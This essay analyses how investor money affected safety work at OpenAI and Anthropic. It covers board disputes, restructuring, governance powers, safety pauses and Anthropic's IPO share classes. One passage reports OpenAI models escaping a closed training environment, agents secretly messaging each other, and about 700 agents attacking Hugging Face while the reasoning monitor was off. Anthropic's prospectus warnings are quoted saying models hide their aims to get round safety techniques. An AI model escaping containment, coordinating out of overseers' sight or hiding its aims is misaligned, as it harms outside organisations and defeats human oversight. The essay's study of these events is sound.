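The dispute may not have been about safety, so its outcome may not show investors defeating a board that cared about safety. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's later review, the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the directors, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying. But trust and safety are hard to separate here, because a board can't oversee safety if it can't rely on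 what managers tell it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures.

Microsoft had influence without a vote because its job offer made the employees' threat to leave credible. Without the offer, employees who left would have had to give up their shares for an uncertain future. The offer meant the directors could lose nearly everyone who could build or test a model.

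### Investors who wanted a new structure

OpenAI's next investors made restructuring a written condition of their funding. In October 2024 they provided $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and according to press reports they could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. If OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year, that maximum would fall by $20 billion, about 150 times the total that donors had ever given.

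When OpenAI announced a restructuring plan in December 2024, it gave as its reason that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under the plan, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no control over the company, and would have funded charitable work in health care, education and science.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene because they supervise charities in their states. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of former employees, academics and others, urged them to block the plan, and OpenAI dropped it in May 2025. The version it completed that October removed the profit caps but left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable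 mission.

Microsoft benefited from the deal. Its licence to OpenAI's technology was supposed to end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, but now lasts until 2032 regardless, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the original plan. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, while Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply them.

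These are the clearest cases of investors changing something at OpenAI. They changed the company's structure, but got only part of what the first plan would have given them.

### Who controls OpenAI now

The Foundation's stake was about 26% of the company when the restructuring took effect. Not For Private Gain (2026) values that stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation can acquire more shares if OpenAI's value grows tenfold within 15 years. But the Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares with special rights. The table lists its main powers, most of which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

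| Power | Who has it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | The Foundation's board | Nearly all its members also sit on the company's board |
| Remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board | Two thirds of the other shareholders can remove them too |
| Block a sale, a change of mission or new voting shares | The Foundation's board | The board can agree to give these rights up |
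| Halt the release of a model | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Its members are part-time |
| Get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to weaken its control | California's attorney general | The agreement requires notice, not consent |

When OpenAI's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is much stricter than the usual one for directors of a public benefit corporation. They can still weigh profit in all other decisions.

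Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety decision. Delaying a model that could help someone make a weapon clearly counts. Spending ten times as much on capability research as on safety research might count as a business decision, although it could matter more than the delay. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation.

The Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's own tests. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

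Kolter has since given some evidence that it does. He testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had held up other models, and that the company hadn't resisted. He didn't give enough detail for outsiders to judge how much these delays affected the company. Two one-day delays would be much weaker evidence of independence than a single three-month delay.

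Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI had also promised that by late October 2026 it would name a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. About a month before that deadline, it hadn't done so. The two directors it had added sat on both the Foundation's and the company's boards, and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.

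### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Musk asked a federal court to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's conversion. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the finding, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

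Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict isn't evidence either way on whether investors corrupted the organisation. The documents and testimony are more useful, but they contain more about the founders' ambitions and quarrels than about investors' instructions. In reply to Musk's first lawsuit, OpenAI published his email about needing billions. The email suggests that the founders wanted to compete at the frontier before they had investors.

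### Do special structures make a difference?

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) doubts that arrangements like OpenAI's do much to protect the public. Outside directors may have the votes, but investors, suppliers and founders control the money, computing power and knowledge that the company needs. Even directors who care only about the public may give way if the company would otherwise fail. They may also know less about the product than insiders do, and so miss dangers that a founder would notice.

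Weiss thinks profit caps are weak too. Suppose an investor has put in $10 million, with returns capped at 100 times that, or $1 billion, and the company can choose between two plans. A careful plan makes the investor's stake worth $800 million for certain. A fast plan makes it worth $3 billion or nothing, with equal probability. Without the cap, the fast plan is worth $1.5 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. With the cap, it is worth only $500 million, so the investor prefers the careful plan. But suppose the investor also sells computing services, which is roughly Microsoft's position, and success under the fast plan would bring $800 million of extra profit from them. The fast plan is then worth $900 million on average, so the investor prefers it again.

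A cap can even discourage safety work. If the investor's stake has already reached a $1 billion cap, the investor gains nothing more when the company spends money now to become more valuable in ten years. Unusual structures can also put off investors and staff, Weiss argues, which would be a loss if the company is developing something valuable responsibly.

Press reports in 2024 described removing OpenAI's cap on investors' returns as a condition of its new valuation. This is some evidence against the argument about caps, because investors would probably not have sought the change if the cap made no difference to them. Even so, limiting what investors earn doesn't necessarily change what managers do.

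The best counterargument to Weiss on control comes from Whitmer, who spoke to 80,000 Hours before Weiss's article appeared. He argues that formal powers give people outside the company something to enforce. The attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks its agreements with them, and shareholders with at least 2% of the shares now have a better chance in court if directors put profit ahead of safety. But few shareholders would want to bring such a case. Whitmer also worries that four volunteers may lack the courage to block a product worth billions.

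The 2023 crisis supports Weiss, since a board with complete legal control couldn't sustain its decision. The delays Kolter described support Whitmer. Perhaps formal power is enough for decisions nobody will fight over, such as a short delay, but not when employees and suppliers have a lot to lose.

### Closed teams and dismissed researchers

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it was promised. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October OpenAI closed another team, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for very powerful AI. In both cases it moved the remaining staff to other teams, so we can't tell from the closures how many people stopped doing safety work.

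More direct evidence of haste came in July 2024, when The Washington Post reported that employees had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 it announced that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar ones, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

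The worst known failure began in May 2026. OpenAI's models found a way out of their closed training environment, and AI agents that were supposed to be isolated began leaving each other messages. Some employees noticed but didn't understand what it meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". In July about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole some of its internal passwords and code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after a public report by Hugging Face. OpenAI's system for checking models' reasoning for warning signs wasn't running on those tests.

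This looks like the neglect that the theory of unmeasured work predicts, because customers and investors couldn't see whether anyone was monitoring an internal test. But Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta pays for its AI from its own revenue.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that communicating with the outside evaluator METR was part of the job and that OpenAI objected to how it was done. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers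 sent. The three also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has made colleagues less willing to disagree about safety, which could be true even if the researchers did break the rules.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI also made its most expensive safety decisions after it removed the profit caps. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. It made these decisions because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking.

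According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety, and the company had committed to pausing at that level of risk in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous models. OpenAI kept that commitment at a financial cost, though it restarted the large run on 28 August. The pause may have cost less than it seems, because chips that aren't training models can sometimes serve customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped selling new $200 ChatGPT subscriptions.

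OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If that work takes up a tenth of OpenAI's total computing power, the monitoring takes up 2% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers won't pay for the monitoring. Investors therefore bear a cost that mostly protects other people.

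A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company has run frontier training without a live internet connection and required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's September paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a frontier training run's safety before continuing it. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

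All this came after a serious accident that the police already knew about, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would slow down in response to a warning alone. Critics also doubt how firmly the company is bound by its safety policies. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework because it leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. OpenAI can be penalised under Californian law for breaking the newer policy. The company says the two policies work together, and that the older one covers practices beyond what the law requires.

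Rivals didn't follow OpenAI's lead. Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, Altman discussed with staff whether the leading developers could pause together. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to the theory of racing, a limit that binds everyone harms each company much less than slowing down alone, so even a company whose owners care only about profit might support one. It might also do so because it is ahead, or because it expects nobody to agree.

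### Why OpenAI hasn't listed

OpenAI, valued at $852 billion in its latest funding round, filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing in June 2026. It said at the time that it might wait, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and said he was happy to meet the demands of safety and alignment "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

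Altman had another reason to wait. Quartz (2026) cites a June New York Times report that advisers gave him a choice between listing sooner at a lower price and waiting until 2027 for a $1 trillion valuation, and that he refused to go below $1 trillion. This was before anyone outside knew about the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* adds that Anthropic was growing faster and OpenAI was still losing money. Since then, OpenAI has struggled to raise as much as it wanted from private investors, and it now aims to list in the first half of 2027.

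Both reasons could be real. Taken at face value, the safety reason is a notable concession, because it implies that the kind of shareholder a developer has affects how much safety work it can do. It would also mean that pressure on OpenAI's safety work will increase next year. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a listing.

### Did investors' money change the safety work?

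| Period | Main source of money | Safety record | What else was changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to early 2019 | Donations | Human-feedback research, GPT-2 held back | Better results needed far more computing power |
| 2019 to 2022 | Capped investments | Safety one of three areas, some safety researchers leave | OpenAI starts selling its models |
| 2023 to mid-2024 | Larger capped investments | Superalignment team created, refused computing power and disbanded | ChatGPT's success, new rivals, the board crisis |
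| Late 2024 to October 2025 | Investments that depend on restructuring | Second team closed, safeguards may depend on rivals | Stronger competition |
| Since October 2025 | Uncapped shares | Attack on Hugging Face, two pauses, disputed dismissals | Far more dangerous models, the attorneys general's conditions |

OpenAI's record doesn't fit well with the idea that the terms of investment drove its neglect of safety, because the neglect didn't clearly worsen as those terms became more favourable to investors. The best-documented neglect, the refusal of computing power to the Superalignment team, happened while profits were capped and the nonprofit had complete control. The most costly precautions came after the caps were removed. The number of safety papers OpenAI published shows no steady trend either. The Future of Life Institute counted far more in 2024 than in 2023, then somewhat fewer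 in 2025.

This doesn't rule out investor influence. Microsoft had already invested billions when the Superalignment team was asking for chips, and managers may have been trying to please future investors long before those investors set any terms. Precautions may also have increased only because the danger did. If a company doubled its safety work while its models became five times as dangerous, counting pauses or papers would not show that it had fallen behind.

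Competition explains many of the same events. OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's tests when it had strong rivals, and openly tied its safeguards to what those rivals did. But it could race only because investors funded it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI had raised about $64 billion and had reportedly committed to $1.4 trillion of data-centre spending by 2033, or about $22 for every dollar raised. A later report put the commitments at more than $665 billion, still far more than OpenAI had raised. Commitments that large give a developer a strong reason to release products quickly, whatever its directors think about safety.

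It is therefore much easier to see how investors' money affected safety work by making OpenAI larger than to see whether it changed the share of effort that goes to safety. The founders already wanted to build very powerful AI when OpenAI relied on donations, but $130 million would not have been enough. Investors' money paid for models that can break into other companies, and for the monitoring and pauses those models now require.

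## Anthropic, from private backers to the stock market

Anthropic has had outside investors since its first year. The earliest were rich people who worried about AI. Cloud providers, venture funds and chipmakers followed, and the public has been able to buy shares on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The company's stated purpose is still the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

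### Investors who shared the founders' fears

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough.

Their first funding round raised $124 million that May. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Tallinn has since written that the founders didn't want venture investors' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He thinks they could have raised just as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation. If he is right, this is a clear case of the selection problem. Founders who cared about safety picked investors who cared about it too, so the investors deserve little credit for Anthropic's early safety work.

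Tallinn describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known AI founders will find money anyway, that his donations grow with his wealth, and that safety research needs those donations most if AI advances quickly. He also admits that investing can look like approval, which made him hesitate and was partly why at least one other person declined to invest.

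Founders cannot always choose who later owns their company's shares. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange owned by Sam Bankman-Fried, who also professed to worry about AI, later bought $500 million of Anthropic's shares. FTX collapsed in 2022, and two years later its bankruptcy estate sold shares to institutional buyers for $884 million, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse. The shares carried no votes, so the sale did not change who ran Anthropic.

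### Suppliers as shareholders

Anthropic soon needed far more money than worried individuals could provide. Amazon and Google, which both sell it computing power, became major investors. By Augment Pulse's count, Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, some of which it will pay only if Anthropic reaches certain milestones. By October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in all, according to Mowshowitz.

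Early reports of the stock-market listing, such as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), put the public sale at $81.3 billion. The final figure was $93.5 billion, 15% more, presumably because the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees from the public sale and a $26 billion private sale to suppliers.

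Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares, but the purchase cut the further financing Anthropic can request from Google to $10 billion, down from $20 billion. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of shares, also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it money to help pay for that equipment. If Anthropic moved half its capability researchers to safety work that needs fewer chips, Broadcom might lose sales even if Anthropic's shares held their value.

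### Five kinds of share

Anthropic divided money and votes among five classes of share in its October 2026 prospectus.

| Class | Holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, the founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
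| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven founders | No | 50.1% on most matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the founders together with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes.

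The founders' control has limits. If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders, so a split among the founders would leave the decision to public shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that staggered terms make it harder for a new owner to replace the board quickly.

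The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses four of the company's seven directors. Under the original design, which Anthropic's lawyers described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of shareholders could override the trust. Fortune (2026) was still calling this investor power a "kill switch" in June. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders had no extra votes before they prepared for the listing.

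NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that shareholders can now dissolve the trust only if all seven founders agree. Going public therefore took formal power away from investors, though people usually expect a listing to do the opposite.

### Who could stop a cut to safety research, and who could order one

Anthropic's executives could probably halve the share of its R&D compute that goes to safety, from the 6% it measured in July to 3%, without asking anyone outside the company. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They reportedly see reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before its release, but a cut in safety compute needn't coincide with a release.

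The board could reverse the cut. The four directors the trust elects can outvote the other three, and a board can replace a chief executive who ignores it. But the directors would first have to notice the cut and think it mattered. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, and both would depend on the executives for much of what they know.

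If the directors approved of the cut, the trustees could replace them. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That seems fair, since such people may be good at spotting dishonesty or a conflict of interest but may struggle to judge whether 3% is enough.

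In a dispute with the trustees, the founders could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and a majority of the shareholders who can vote also approved. A single founder who sided with the trustees could therefore block the move. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees could ally against the trustees over, for example, whether to delay a model for more tests. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

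Employees have a lot of money at stake in such a dispute. NPR puts the combined value of their shares at $232 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost them about $23 billion on paper. According to the theory of staff shares, employees who hold shares resist costly delays more than colleagues who receive only a salary. Anthropic's employees may be an exception, since many joined because they worried about AI, but the company now has more than 5,000 employees, and the newer ones may have joined for other reasons.

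Public shareholders couldn't order the cut. Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They can sell their shares, which would reduce what Anthropic raises in its next share sale and leave employees poorer. Amazon and Google have no votes either, but Anthropic needs their computing power. Weiss's doubts about the power of OpenAI's outside directors also apply to Anthropic.

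Delaware law also lets shareholders sue if directors fail to balance profit against the company's public purpose. In a private company, they need 2% of the shares, which would have cost about $30 billion at Anthropic's listing price. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. Courts usually defer to directors who have weighed the interests at all, so a suit over a smaller safety budget would probably fail. Shareholders who think Anthropic spends too much on safety could also sue.

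The founders who run the company, especially Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, are therefore best placed to cut safety research. The share structure protects that research from investors much better than from the founders. How strong this protection is depends on whether the founders care about safety as much as they say, and whether competition or wealth changes their minds.

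It is even less clear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. A law professor interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) hadn't seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to leave such decisions to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has a written right to halt a release.

### What Anthropic tells people who buy its shares

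Anthropic's prospectus states that directors must balance the mission and profit, as at any public benefit corporation, but it doesn't promise to put the mission first. OpenAI's directors are formally under a stricter duty when they decide on safety. Anthropic's wording still helps its directors, because a shareholder who has read it would find it hard to claim later that a delay for safety was a surprise.

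Anthropic also warns buyers that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports. Some of the more specific warnings are about safety research itself:

- Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models.
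- The models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by hiding their aims, and Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
- A catastrophe could cost more than any one insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could pay.

The last warning also weakens the case for compulsory insurance as a remedy for limited liability, at least for the largest harms.

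Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how much Anthropic will do about the risks. Nolan calls the warnings perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to sell shares, while Mowshowitz complains that they understate the danger. Both could be right, since the warnings are extraordinary for a listed company but mild compared with what Dario Amodei has said elsewhere. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

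Anthropic is much more definite about its rivals. By Mowshowitz's reading, its central plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to competitors if it doesn't. It also treats slowing development as a job for the whole industry together, though it is willing to act alone on smaller measures, such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

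### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready for them, even if other developers continued. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It now promises regular public reports on risk, and would consider a delay if it thought it was ahead of its competitors and the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

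The new condition is much weaker than the old one. A developer in second place would never have to pause under it. If every developer adopted the same rule and each believed that another was ahead, nobody would pause, however dangerous the models became.

Anthropic had no public shareholders when it made this change, so they didn't cause it. It raised $30 billion from private investors in the same month and may already have been considering a listing, but its stated reason for the change matches the theory of racing.

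In the same month, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence department labelled the company a national security risk. Anthropic sued and largely won in a district court in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September. The refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue on principle, though a company can recover more easily from refusing a customer than from falling behind its competitors.

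On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite its abandoned promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, so their objections differ.

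Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. This could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful developer, because the company with the most advanced models is the most likely to build a dangerous one first. When Nolan asked about the break with the safety movement, a spokesperson said that Anthropic wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

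Dario Amodei went further at the listing ceremony, saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". This is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, in which Anthropic says it won't slow down alone. Perhaps he meant that Anthropic would delay a model that failed its tests, but wouldn't stop developing better ones. If the two conflict, the prospectus is probably the better guide, since Anthropic's lawyers checked it and investors can sue over false statements in it.

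### Does commercial success help or hurt?

Anthropic's defenders say that its revenue pays for safety research that nobody else could afford. The amounts support this claim, since a 6% share for safety research is $600 million of every $10 billion that Anthropic spends on R&D compute, nearly seven times the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's researchers can also study its most advanced models before anyone else sees them. The defenders also argue that if people who worry about AI refused to build it, others who don't worry would build it only slightly later.

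They also say that Anthropic influences its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's, but the British government was asking developers for such policies at the time, so Anthropic may deserve only part of the credit. Rivals have also influenced Anthropic, which gave up its promise to pause ten months after OpenAI tied its own safeguards to what its competitors did.

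Critics think that commercial success has committed Anthropic to racing. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum popular with effective altruists, relays one critic's claim that fundraising and competition shape the company's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. The strongest evidence is the size of Anthropic's spending commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its computing commitments at $895.4 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The $131 billion it had on hand before the listing and the $117 billion it has just raised would together cover little more than a quarter of them.

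Anthropic can easily afford a short delay. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, and the money from the listing alone would cover a loss of that size every quarter for about 50 years. The listing probably makes a three-month pause easier but a permanent slowdown harder, because investors and suppliers now expect a much larger company.

Nobody can directly observe how AI would have developed without Anthropic, so it is hard to judge whether the company has helped overall. Suppose that without Anthropic, very dangerous AI would arrive in six years, and safety researchers would solve 10% of the necessary problems each year, or 60% in total. If competition from Anthropic brings dangerous AI forward to five years, researchers have to solve 12% a year to reach the same total. Anthropic therefore helps only if it speeds up safety work by a larger proportion than it speeds up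 capability. Its defenders believe that rivals would have moved almost as fast without it. Its critics point out that it makes some of the most capable models, which gives other developers a reason to hurry.

People also disagree about how hard the safety problems are. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks good if the problems mostly need competent people who care, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they need much more. A careful company at the frontier is worth a lot if the problems are easier, but if they are harder, time matters more than anything Anthropic can buy with its revenue, and even the best company does harm by speeding up the race.

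Anthropic clearly pays for more safety research than its first backers could have funded. There is less support for the claim that it makes its rivals safer, especially since February. Its record also suggests that friendly investors and founders with most of the votes don't free a developer from competitive pressure. All of Anthropic's formal protections guard against shareholders, but it blamed other developers when it gave up its most important safety promise.

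### What to look for in the filings

Anthropic has been a public company for a little over two weeks, and nothing can yet be inferred about its safety work from its share price. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, when American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Nolan reported on 28 November that the company's value had since fallen from about $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion. Investors may have changed their minds about Anthropic, or about AI companies in general. Bernstein found that patent quality declined over the five years after companies listed on the stock market, so a similar change at Anthropic might not be visible before 2031.

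Anthropic's first annual report, due by the end of March 2027, should show total research spending and any change in its computing commitments. Readers can also compare the report's warnings with those in the prospectus. If Anthropic no longer warned that its models can hide their aims, for example, the change would reflect either real research progress or more cautious lawyers.

Listed companies also have to explain how they pay their top executives, so outsiders will learn whether bonuses depend on revenue, release dates or some measure of safety. Anthropic must report within four business days if a director leaves or if it changes its charter, which would make a fight between the founders and the trust hard to hide. Executives who sell shares have to report it within two business days.

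None of these filings has to include the share of research that goes to safety. The Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, writes that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery", and a regular, audited version of the 6% figure would be a good start. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic held back a finished model for several months on safety grounds while a rival was gaining customers and Anthropic's share price was falling. Its quarterly revenue would show roughly what the delay had cost.
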